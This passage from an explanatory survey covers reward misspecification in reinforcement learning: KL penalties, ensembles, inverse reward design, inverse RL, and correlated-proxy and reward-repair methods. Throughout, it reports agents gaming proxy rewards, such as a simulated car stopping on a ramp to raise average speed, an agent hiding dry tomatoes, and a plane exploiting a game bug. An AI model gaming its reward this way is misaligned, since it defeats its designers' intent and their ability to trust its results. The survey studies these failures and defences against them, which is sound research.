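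All of these comparisons used answers from the original language model. With fresh labels, people judge what the current policy does, including any exploit it has just found. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. In the earlier reinforcement learning example, with α = 1 and β = 0.4, a policy that moves a distance of 10 against one reward model gains only 0.8. If the researchers collect new comparisons and fit a new reward model after every 2.5 units, each of the four stages gains about 1.6, for a total of about 6.3. In general, splitting a distance d into k equal stages adds βd log k to the gain.

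That calculation assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to hold only up to some number of stages and did not test it. Fresh labels also don't reduce the part of the loss caused by random noise. The work on Atari games is better evidence that fresh labels help, but bad play in those tasks was usually easy to recognise. Aouad and colleagues leave collecting labels during training to future work, so the slow growth they report probably shouldn't count against the practice.

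### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

The most common safeguard for language models is to subtract a penalty from the reward:

reward = r − τ log(π / π₀).

Here r is the reward model's score for an answer, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting policy give that answer, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. If τ is 0.1, an answer that has become 100 times more likely loses 0.46 points. The strange gymnastics summary would have lost far more, because the starting model would hardly ever have written it. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain that without such a penalty the policy may drift away from the starting policy and exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

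Gao and colleagues found that the penalty did not change the true reward at any given distance from the starting policy. It only made training settle sooner, much like stopping it early. The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given distance, so the gap between predicted and true reward grew. They caution that this result may depend on the settings they used.

If they are right, the penalty limits the damage from a bad reward model without making the model any better. Somebody still has to decide how far the policy may move, and the best distance depends on where the true reward peaks, which can't be seen from the proxy. According to Aouad and colleagues, the permitted KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would justify an increase of about 2.3. However, they tested this by selecting and reweighting answers from a fixed model,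 not by training one. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for the same improvement, so these numbers can't be applied to it directly.

The penalty also discourages excellent and nonsensical answers equally if the starting model would never have given them. And it is useful only if the starting policy is already fairly good, as was the model that had learned to imitate human summaries. It would not help a Pong player that starts by moving at random.

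### Ensembles and discounts for uncertainty

Another approach is to identify where the reward model is unreliable. Researchers fit several models, called an *ensemble*, to the same comparisons, using different random starting points or different samples of the data. The models should give similar scores to familiar behaviour and different scores to behaviour that the data barely cover. Suppose three models give an ordinary answer 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points, and a strange one 4.0, 0.5 and −0.3. The strange answer has the higher average, 1.4 against 1.0. But under a cautious rule that counts only the lowest score, the ordinary answer ranks higher, by 0.9 to −0.3.

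Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models in 2017, but an average can still favour the strange answer, as it does here. Later researchers have tried more cautious rules. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies, including one by Huang and colleagues (2025), as evidence that ensembles and pessimistic scoring can reduce overoptimisation. The title of another of these studies, by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023), says that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". One would expect this if the models share some mistakes. If longer summaries usually won the comparisons the models were fitted to, the models will probably all overrate length, and their agreement will look like confidence.

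*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) uses disagreement among the people who give feedback as a second warning sign. The method trains several estimates of how much reward each action will eventually bring, and measures how much the annotators' ratings of that action vary. The more the estimates or the ratings vary, the less weight the reward gets. In small gridworlds, this cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods, some of which used ensembles alone. Singha also reports almost no safety violations with up to 30% noise in the ratings.

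These numbers are impressive, but the annotators were simulated and the strongest result comes from very simple environments. The method also assumes that the estimates or the annotators will disagree more when the reward's error is larger. This seems reasonable for behaviour nobody has seen before, but the people who approved of the hovering robot hand all saw the same misleading picture. Their ratings would have varied little, and models fitted to them would also have agreed, so the discount would have left most of the mistaken reward in place.

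## A gridworld with lava: inferring the goal from a written reward or from demonstrations

An agent can also treat parts of a hand-written reward as uncertain if it has reason to doubt them. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues derive such reasons from the setting for which the designer wrote the reward. In their example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward function covers only those. Later the robot encounters lava, and nothing in the reward function discourages it from driving through.

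Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, not as the definition of it. Her reward function led to good behaviour on maps of grass and dirt. Adding a heavy penalty for lava would not have changed that behaviour, so its absence isn't evidence that she doesn't mind lava.

### From a written reward to a range of possible goals

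The method describes each route by its *features*, φ, which in this example are the numbers of dirt, grass and lava squares the robot crosses. A reward function is a list of weights, w, one for each feature, and a route's reward is w·φ, each count multiplied by its weight and added up. Alice wrote the weights w̃, and the weights she really wants are w*. If the robot follows w̃ on the training maps, its routes have the average features φ̃. The probability that Alice writes w̃ is then

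P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃).

Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it makes the robot behave well on the training maps, judged by what she really wants. β measures how good she is at choosing such a function. At β = 0 she picks at random, and at a high β she nearly always picks one of the best.

Bayes' rule turns this around and gives the probability that some weights w are the ones Alice wants:

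P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is how plausible w was before Alice wrote anything. Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w·φ) over all the reward functions she could have written, each with its own average features φ. Dividing by Z(w) keeps weights from seeming likely just because they give every route a high value.

No route on the training maps crosses lava, whatever reward function the robot follows. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in exp(β w·φ̃) and in every term of Z(w), so it has no effect on the result. After reading Alice's reward function, the robot is exactly as uncertain about lava as it was before.

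To illustrate the calculation, suppose each dirt square gives a reward of −1. Grass gives either −1 or −4, and a lava square is either deadly (−20) or full of treasure (+18). All four combinations are equally likely at first. On the training map, a short route crosses two grass squares and two dirt squares, and a long one crosses six dirt squares. Alice can write a reward function with grass at −1, which sends the robot along the short route, or at −4, which sends it along the long one. She chooses −4.

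If she really minds grass, the long route is worth −6 to her and the short one −10. With β = 1, she would write −4 with probability

e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.98.

If she doesn't mind it, the short route is worth −4, and the probability is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴) ≈ 0.12. The robot can therefore be 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or about 89%, sure that she minds grass. The probability that lava is deadly is still 50%.

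On a new map, a direct route crosses three dirt squares and one lava square, and a detour crosses eight dirt squares. Alice's program gives any unknown square the same score as dirt.

| Route | Written reward | If lava is deadly | If lava is treasure | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −4 | −23 | 15 | −4 | −23 |
| Detour | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that follows the written reward takes the direct route. So does one that maximises the average over the possible rewards, because the average value of lava here happens to be −1, the same as dirt. Being uncertain about the reward doesn't protect the robot if it considers only the average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the detour. Some researchers use the same cautious rule with ensembles of reward models. However, if there is treasure on the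 direct route, the robot scores 23 points less by taking the detour.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and on the test maps 5% of the squares were lava. They measured how often the robot entered a lava square. The cautious robot reliably avoided lava when it could tell the terrain types apart, but a robot that took the written reward literally did not.

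In a second version, representing reward hacking, the robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, one sensor classified lava as grass and the other classified it as the target. A reward function based on either sensor would have worked equally well in training, so the cautious robot relied on neither alone and went to the real target, where both agreed.

In the other two versions, which were more realistic, the robot received 50 numbers for each square instead of a terrain label, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. When the designer fitted the reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 samples of familiar terrain, the method worked about as well as before. It did worse when the designer first trained a classifier to label each square as grass, dirt or target and then wrote a reward for the labels. The classifier had no label for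 lava, so it had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target.

The worst case also depends on where zero is set for each possible reward. Adding the same amount to every route's score doesn't affect an agent that maximises the average across the possible rewards, but it can change a cautious agent's choice if the amount differs between those rewards. The average features of the training routes worked best of the reference points the researchers tried. So the robot's caution was partly a preference for routes like those in training, much as the KL penalty keeps a language model close to its starting policy.

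These results depend on strong assumptions. Computing Z(w) exactly would require finding the robot's best behaviour for every reward function Alice could have written, so the researchers approximated it, and even the approximation was practical only in small environments. The reward also has to be a weighted sum of the features. If the only terrain features were red, green and blue values, probably no set of weights would express what Alice wants. The researchers also simulated the designers and did not test the method on reward functions that people had written.

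Real designers are probably the bigger difficulty, because the method assumes that the written reward works well in the setting its designer had in mind. More than half of the experts whom Booth and colleagues tested failed to write such a reward. Given the reward function that made it best to drink forever, inverse reward design would infer that the designer wanted a drinking agent. Similarly, if the racing boat's designers wrote the reward for a course that already had the lagoon, the method would conclude that they probably wanted the boat to circle. It can help only with loopholes that first appear in a new setting.

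Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that robots will eventually have to ask the designer about what they are unsure of. This seems right, since a robot that is only cautious will avoid treasure as well as lava.

### Demonstrations, and the many rewards that fit them

One of the approximations in Lavaland replaces the written reward with demonstrations. The robot computes how it would behave on the training maps under Alice's reward function, treats β copies of that behavior as expert demonstrations, and infers the reward from them. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*. Russell posed the problem in 1998, and Ng and Russell published algorithms for it in 2000.

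The Gradient sets out their test of whether a reward function fits an expert's behaviour. Call the expert's action in each state a₁. The expert is behaving optimally if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of each state, I is the identity matrix, and P₁ and Pₐ contain the probabilities of moving from one state to another under actions a₁ and a, respectively. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to an agent that always acts like the expert. The condition therefore requires the expert's action to lead, on average, to states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

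A reward that is the same in every state, whether 0 or 5, always passes this test, because the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0. To choose among the candidates, Ng and Russell preferred reward functions under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and ones that reward only a few states. These rules of thumb are sensible, but they aren't evidence about the expert.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an agent can perform nearly as well as the expert even if it never recovers the expert's reward. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, an agent that collects the same average amount of each feature as the expert gets the same return, whatever the weights are. Wrong weights matter only when the agent has to do better than the expert or work in a new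 environment, which is when a reward function is most useful.

More varied demonstrations can reduce the ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that a learner can identify the reward from demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors. Their proof applies to experts who choose actions with a certain kind of randomness, so the learner must know how the expert turns a reward into actions.

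### Telling a goal from a mistake

People rarely follow such a rule exactly. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A method that assumes the student plans well would infer that the student likes losing sleep and missing deadlines. One that assumes the student overvalues short-term rewards might infer that the student loves writing at night. An assistant that accepted this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

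Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can never settle such questions. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which contains all of the person's skill and all of their biases. The planner turns the reward into a policy, p(R) = π. An observer can see π but neither p nor R. For any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two, if only one that ignores the reward and always produces that policy. Several explanations of the student's behaviour therefore make exactly the same predictions:

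| How the student chooses | What the student wants |
|---|---|
| Plans sensibly but underestimates how long writing takes | To finish on time |
| Acts this way whatever the goal is | Nothing |
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | To do exactly what the student does |
| Plans like the student in the top row, but against the goal | Not to finish on time |

Watching the student write a hundred more papers would not help, because all four explanations would also predict those papers. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so the ambiguity doesn't come from a shortage of data. The ambiguity can also lead to a large loss, because whatever an agent does without knowing the true reward function, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the agent's loss at least half of the largest possible.

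Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the evidence equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Adding one short step, which applies the planner to the reward, makes any such program produce the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a planner that follows the same policy whatever the reward needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code, so this explanation is about as simple as any can be. Simplicity also can't distinguish a person's goal from its exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

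The proof covers these two claims for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation people would accept is more complicated than the policy. It has to state exactly how strong each bias is and explain, for instance, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. This part is plausible, but the main conclusion hardly depends on it, because a preference for simplicity won't pick out that explanation unless it is simpler than the others.

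### Assumptions that make inference possible

People routinely infer each other's goals and often agree about them, even though the theorem applies to human observers too. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they make. They call these *normative assumptions* and think that a few simple ones might be enough to infer the rest from data.

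The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational: the better an action is, the more often they take it. This rules out the student who plans against the goal. To assume less, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate how simulated people with various biases plan. They still had to assume that the person plans the same way on similar tasks, and either is close to optimal or has a known goal in some of the tasks. Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong one, but the network planned so inaccurately that its errors outweighed this benefit. The researchers recommend combining data with what psychologists already know about human biases.

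Another reply is to use more kinds of evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat nearly everything a person does around a robot as a choice from a set of options C. If r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that option c stands for, the person chooses c with probability

exp(βr(c)) / (sum of exp(βr(c′)) over all options c′ in C).

This is the formula for learning from comparisons when the options are two video clips. In a demonstration, the options are all the routes the person could have shown. Writing a reward function is also a choice, as in Lavaland, and so is switching the robot off instead of leaving it alone. Shoes lined up by the door are evidence too, because somebody chose to put them there.

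One such choice could settle whether lava is deadly or treasure, which Alice's reward function left open. Suppose the robot is about to enter the lava square, reaching the target just beyond it is worth 10 points, and Alice switches the robot off. Stopping is 10 points better than going on if lava is deadly and 28 points worse if it is treasure. Even with β at 0.1, her choice raises the probability that lava is deadly from 50% to about 93%.

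But the calculation assumes that Alice pressed the switch because of the lava. If she was only saving the battery, the robot's confident conclusion has no support. Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot's inferences can get worse if it is wrong about which options a person was considering. Adding new kinds of evidence doesn't avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified, because each kind needs its own assumption about how people choose.

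People can also help a robot learn the reward by choosing actions that make their goal clear. In *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, proposed in 2016, a person and a robot share the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. This gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to watch and ask questions. A good demonstration may therefore differ from the most efficient way of doing the task. The robot still needs a model of the person, and that model now has to account for the person's beliefs about how the robot learns.

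### When the assumptions are wrong

Researchers can't easily test these methods on people, because nobody knows a person's true reward function. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with known biases. A learner that treated a systematically biased person as merely noisy could reach worse conclusions than one that ignored the person's behaviour. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did better than one that assumed noise.

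A biased person can reveal more about what they want than a rational one if the learner has the right model of them. For example, a far-sighted driver might merge and stay in lane whether or not they like speed, while a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, which shows their preference. In small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality tested were, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality.

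How accurate the model has to be is in dispute. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an arbitrarily small error in the model can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. But their example puts the person's bias on exactly the actions that the learner happens to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice. Under an extra condition on how smoothly behaviour changes with the reward, they also prove that

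expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the KL divergence between the person's behaviour and the model's predictions, and c is larger the more sharply behaviour depends on the reward. Halving D then halves the limit on the error.

Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people who tried to land a simulated spacecraft. The pilots tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach the pad. The learner's estimate of the pad's location improved steadily as the researchers changed its model of the pilot from a nearly perfect one to one that flew like these people. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number. The researchers measured the error in the reward rather than how badly an agent maximising it would behave, because some environments greatly amplify small errors. An agent that searches for flaws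 in its reward may well amplify them too.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They prove that if the learner assumes even a slightly wrong discount factor, nothing guarantees that the inferred reward is close to the true one. The reason goes back to potential-based shaping. Two people who discount at 0.99 behave identically if their rewards differ only by 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s), so a learner that watches them will infer the same reward for both. But suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.98. The difference between their rewards is then

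[0.98Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] + 0.01Φ(s′).

The part in brackets is harmless shaping at 0.98, but the rest is a real difference in what the two people want. For a room with a potential of 1,000, that difference is 10 points per visit. Potentials can be arbitrarily large, so the difference can be too, and the learner must be badly wrong about at least one of the two people. The same happens if the learner is slightly wrong about what actions lead to, but not if it misjudges how noisy the person's choices are.

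This matters because estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. But the theorem concerns guarantees that hold for every possible reward, and presumably few people have goals with enormous hidden potentials. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards may avoid the problem, although the restriction must not exclude the true reward. Their result is compatible with the spacecraft experiment. Small errors in the model may usually do little harm, but a developer can't rely on this without knowing something about the person's goals beforehand.

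Recent work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the usual assumption that the person's policy stays the same, and infers the preferences of someone who is still learning. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that if experts are slightly mistaken about the objective, the learned reward works about as well in new environments as the experts would. The proof requires that some reward close to the true one explains the experts' behavior in every environment. The student's missed deadline probably doesn't meet this condition, because the student was mistaken about time, not the goal.

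These methods require the designer to specify a model of the human instead of the goal: how far ahead people look, what they believe, which options they were considering and how often they make mistakes. This can be a good exchange, because one model may serve for many tasks and psychologists have studied human decisions for decades, whereas nobody has studied what Alice wants from her robot. But a mistake in the model may be harder to find than a mistake in a written reward. An engineer can watch a boat going in circles and see that something is wrong. A model that gets a person's goal backwards can still predict everything the person does, so checking its predictions against the person's behaviour would not reveal the error.

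## Traffic, pandemic and insulin simulators: written, learned and repaired rewards compared

A fair comparison of written and learned rewards needs tasks in which researchers can measure the true reward but the agent never receives it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built such tasks to study written rewards, and other researchers have since used most of them to test learned rewards.

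The comparison used four environments. In a traffic simulator, the agent controls the acceleration of a few self-driving cars among simulated human-driven cars. In a pandemic simulator, it tightens or loosens social distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In a medical simulator, it decides every five minutes how much insulin to give a patient with type 1 diabetes. In the fourth, the Atari game Riverraid, it flies a plane over a river.

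Pan and colleagues wrote nine proxy rewards with three kinds of deliberate flaws. A reward with the *wrong weights* includes everything that matters but gives the factors the wrong relative importance. One with the *wrong concept* measures something related to the goal, such as car speed instead of commuting time. One with the *wrong scope* measures too small a part of the world. For example, a city that monitors speed only on highways may push traffic jams into local streets.

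| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Kind | Did true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | penalises acceleration too little | weights | no |
| Traffic | penalises lane changes too little | weights | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | uses speed instead of commuting time | concept | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | measures speed only near the merge | scope | yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | gives health too little weight | weights | no |
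| Pandemic | ignores political cost | concept | yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | gives smooth movement too little weight | weights | no |
| Riverraid | adds a penalty for shooting | concept | no |
| Insulin | uses health risk instead of cost | concept | yes |

The last column shows how true reward changed as the agent's neural network got larger. It fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it dropped sharply at a particular size. It fell for only one of the four rewards with wrong weights, compared with four of the other five. Nine cases are too few to establish a pattern, but this one is plausible, because a reward with wrong weights still includes every consideration and so gives the agent some reason to attend to each.

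### A car that never joins the highway

In one of the traffic tasks, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward depends mainly on the average commuting time. The proxy replaces this with the average speed of all the cars, and faster traffic normally means shorter trips. Agents with small networks merged, which slowed the cars on the highway slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

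Some invented numbers show why this pays. Suppose that 20 cars on the highway drive at 30 metres per second if nobody merges and at 28 if one car does, and that the merging car drives at 20. The average speeds are

merging: (20 × 28 + 20) / 21 ≈ 27.6

stopping: (20 × 30 + 0) / 21 ≈ 28.6

so the proxy favours stopping. Over a distance of 3 kilometres, the average trip takes 109 seconds if the car merges. If the car is still on the ramp after ten minutes, the average is at least 124 seconds, and it keeps rising. The average speed stays the same, because a car can't go slower than zero however long it is stuck. Speed and commuting time therefore rank ordinary driving in much the same way, and come apart when a car hardly moves.

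### What more capable agents did

Pan and colleagues increased the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried longer training in Riverraid, finer control over the cars and more testing for infections in the pandemic. Each change lowered the true reward in the example where they tried it, although more testing for infections lowered it only slightly. This is better evidence than Gao and colleagues' comparison of two language model sizes that stronger optimisers find more flaws.

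But more capable agents did not always do worse. In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded the plane for staying alive and penalised it for shooting, while the true reward was the game's score. Agents with larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points by passing checkpoints, so the flawed reward did no harm. Some agents did, however, find a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without firing. The effect of a flaw may also depend on how the agent becomes more capable. With the proxy that undervalued smooth movement, the true reward did not decline as networks grew, but it rose and then fell with longer training.

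The sudden drops are a problem for testing because a designer who tries a reward on small agents may see nothing wrong. Checking whether the proxy and true rewards are correlated doesn't help much either, since the correlation was positive in most cases, including some with reward hacking. Pan and colleagues also reported three detectors meant to identify bad policies by how differently they acted from a trusted one, but each did little better than chance on at least one of five tasks.

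Some of the failures depend on what the researchers chose to call the true reward. In the pandemic simulator, the larger network tightened restrictions early, which kept both intensive care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure only because the true reward includes a political penalty for restricting people before they can see an outbreak. In the insulin simulator, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment. An emergency visit cost $1,350, as much as about 4,200 units of insulin at $0.32 each. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much insulin that treatment became more expensive. Many people would say that health is the goal and cost is the poor proxy, and later papers that use this simulator define the rewards that way.

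### Keeping the agent close to a known policy

One response to a flawed reward is to keep it and limit how far the agent may move from a policy that already works tolerably well, called the *base policy*. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that designers pick a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour they have in mind, such as normal driving, but that training then leads the agent to behaviour where it no longer does, such as waiting on a ramp indefinitely. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as doing worse on the true reward than the base policy after optimising such a proxy.

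The usual penalty for language models compares how likely two policies are to take each action. This can be too weak in a long task. A policy that gives slightly less insulin every five minutes takes nearly the same actions as the base policy, but over 20 days it can leave the patient's blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how much time the two policies spend in each situation. If the shares are μ(s) for the new policy and μ₀(s) for the base policy, the agent maximises

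proxy return − λ√χ², where χ² = (sum of μ(s)² / μ₀(s)) − 1

and λ sets the strength of the constraint. Suppose that a car stands still 1% of the time under the base policy and 50% under the new one. Then χ² is 0.25/0.01 + 0.25/0.99 − 1, or about 24.3. The KL divergence between the same shares is only 1.6, so χ² discourages rare situations much more strongly.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this on the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks and on a tomato garden from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. The agent waters tomatoes by walking over them, and at every step each tomato has a 3% chance of drying out. The reward counts the tomatoes that look watered. In the original version, the agent can put a bucket over its head so that it sees no dry tomatoes and collects the full reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* concedes that this may seem unfair, because the agent has no way of knowing that the bucket is less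 legitimate than, say, turning on a sprinkler. Laidlaw and colleagues replace the bucket with a sprinkler that only makes the tomatoes look watered.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

| Task | Proxy alone | Base policy | Proxy with constraint | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
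| Insulin | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In every task, optimising the flawed reward without a constraint did much worse than keeping the base policy. With the constraint, agents in traffic and insulin gained about 85% of what training on the true reward would have added to the base policy. In the pandemic they gained only 11%, presumably because the best strategies were very different from the base policy. These figures are favourable because the researchers reported results for the value of λ that scored best on the true reward in each task. A designer without access to the true reward would have to choose λ some other way.

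Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take this approach further by training the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of all reward functions that have a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy. Their agents had better worst-case results than those of Laidlaw and colleagues. But the designer has to supply the correlation, and neither method corrects the proxy's mistakes.

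### Learning only the correction

Human comparisons can correct those mistakes without replacing the whole reward. Any true reward equals the written one plus some correction, so a researcher can use

r̂ = r_proxy + g

where a neural network supplies g for each step and the comparisons determine what it learns. If the written reward is wrong in only a few situations, g can be zero nearly everywhere, which should take less data to learn than a complete reward function.

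*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to robots. In two of the simulated tasks, agents succeeded at most 60% of the time when trained on simple starting rewards alone, and reached 100% when a learned correction was added. The starting reward also gave some protection against bad feedback. When a program deliberately answered 10% of the comparisons wrongly in a button-pressing task, agents succeeded 99% of the time with a hand-written reward plus a learned correction, and 16% with a reward learned from scratch. With 15% wrong answers, the figures were 46% and 2%.

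These written rewards were incomplete, but most of them led the robot towards its task, for instance by rewarding it for bringing its hand closer to an object. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started with rewards that led the agent badly astray. They used the same four tasks as Laidlaw and colleagues, with a harder layout for the tomato garden. Their method, *preference-based reward repair*, works in rounds:

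1. Train an agent on the current reward, which at first is the written one.
2. Collect some of its runs and an equal number from a *reference policy*, and compare each run in one group with each run in the other.
3. Fit g to all the comparisons so far, and start the next round with the corrected reward.

The reference policy can be mediocre, because its purpose is to provide a contrast with the agent's behavior. In the pandemic task, it imitated strategies that governments had used, and in the traffic task, it imitated a few examples of ordinary driving. An agent that blocks the ramp will produce many similar runs, and comparing them with each other gives little information about what is wrong with them.

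The correction minimises

loss = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻.

L_pref is the usual cross-entropy loss for comparisons. L⁺ penalises any correction to pairs of runs that the written reward already ranks correctly. L⁻ applies to pairs that the written reward ranks wrongly, and penalises only corrections to the preferred run.

Suppose the written reward gives 10 points to a run that blocks the ramp and 6 to a reference run that merges, but the person prefers merging. To predict this choice with 88% confidence, the corrected reward must put merging 2 points ahead, a change of 6 points. L_pref is the same whether merging gains 6 points or blocking loses 6. But L⁻ is based on the square of the correction to the preferred run, so it is 36 if merging gains the points and 0 if blocking loses them. The correction therefore mainly lowers the score of the overrated run.

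In the tomato garden, the reference policy visits only three of the nine tomatoes. With L_pref alone, the correction raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did, so the agent went to the same three tomatoes and ignored the rest. If the correction instead lowers the reward for standing in the sprinkler, the written reward for all nine tomatoes remains, and visiting them becomes the best remaining option.

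The extra terms are based on the assumption that written rewards are usually wrong because they are too high, as the boat race's score was for its targets. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reduce the terms' weight as evidence accumulates, so that comparisons can still raise a reward that is too low. They also note that the method can get stuck. Once the agent does better than the reference policy and the reward function scores it higher, further comparisons between the two give little reason to change the reward, even if a much better policy exists.

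### Results in the four tasks

After two rounds, repair was clearly ahead of the alternatives in the pandemic, insulin and tomato tasks, and level with learning from scratch in traffic. Those two rounds used 722 comparisons each in the traffic and tomato tasks, 3,042 for insulin and 12,482 for the pandemic. By the end, repair had matched or beaten every other method in all four tasks. The researchers ran repair and the other methods that learn from comparisons nine times each. In every task except traffic, repair's lead over each of the others was statistically significant in at least one round.

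Learning from scratch used the approach of Christiano and colleagues, with added runs from the reference policy. It sometimes caught up, but its performance often rose and then fell as more comparisons came in. The tomato garden shows how this can happen. The comparisons always favored visiting more tomatoes, and after about 1,800 comparisons the reward model gave points for entering any tomato's square. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato, but the agent settled on a single tomato and collected points there indefinitely. The learned reward had much the same flaw as the reward that sent the boat in circles.

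Cao and colleagues' method also did badly in the garden, although it started from the same written reward as repair. It compared the agent's own runs, and in all of them the agent headed for the sprinkler. The agent passed more tomatoes on the way in some runs than in others, so the correction raised the reward for those tomatoes but gave the agent no reason to visit the far side of the garden. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the method worked for robots because the written rewards there already led to useful progress.

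Repair also did better than training on the written reward under a constraint. The researchers used the true reward to choose the constraint's type and strength, which favoured constrained training. But most of their reference policies were weaker than the base policies that Laidlaw and colleagues used, and a constrained agent can't move far from a weak policy. The result probably shows that repair depends less on a good starting policy than constrained training does. Repair worked nearly as well even with an untrained reference policy that acted at random.

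The written reward mattered more. When the researchers replaced it with a neural network with random parameters, repair failed to reach good performance in the tomato garden, and they recommend learning the reward from scratch in such cases. Repair still worked when the reward was too low in places instead of too high, though it took more comparisons in the garden.

The repaired rewards could be overoptimised too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new agents on them for longer than they had trained agents during the repair. In traffic and the pandemic, the new agents did as well as before or better. In the insulin task, they eventually got worse, though the same reward had produced nearly optimal treatment earlier in training. The researchers suggest training a new agent for only as long as the agents used in the repair. This advice is sensible, but it means the repaired reward is reliable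 only for about as much optimisation as it has already been tested with.

### Preferences without human error

In the repair experiments, a program gave the feedback instead of people. It computed the true reward of each run and chose between runs with the Bradley-Terry formula, so it made random mistakes, mostly when two runs were about equally good. In the tomato garden, slightly more noise had no effect on repair. Performance declined when the researchers doubled the noise setting, which would make a comparison that had been right 90% of the time right only 75% of the time.

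But the program's mistakes were never consistent, unlike those of the people who judged the hovering robot hand. In the traffic task, someone watching the highway might prefer the run with fast, smooth traffic and overlook the one car on the ramp. The written reward has the same flaw, so L⁺ would treat the pair as correctly ranked and discourage any correction. Repair works best if people's mistakes differ from those in the written reward, but they may often be the same, since the designer and the judges can easily overlook the same thing.

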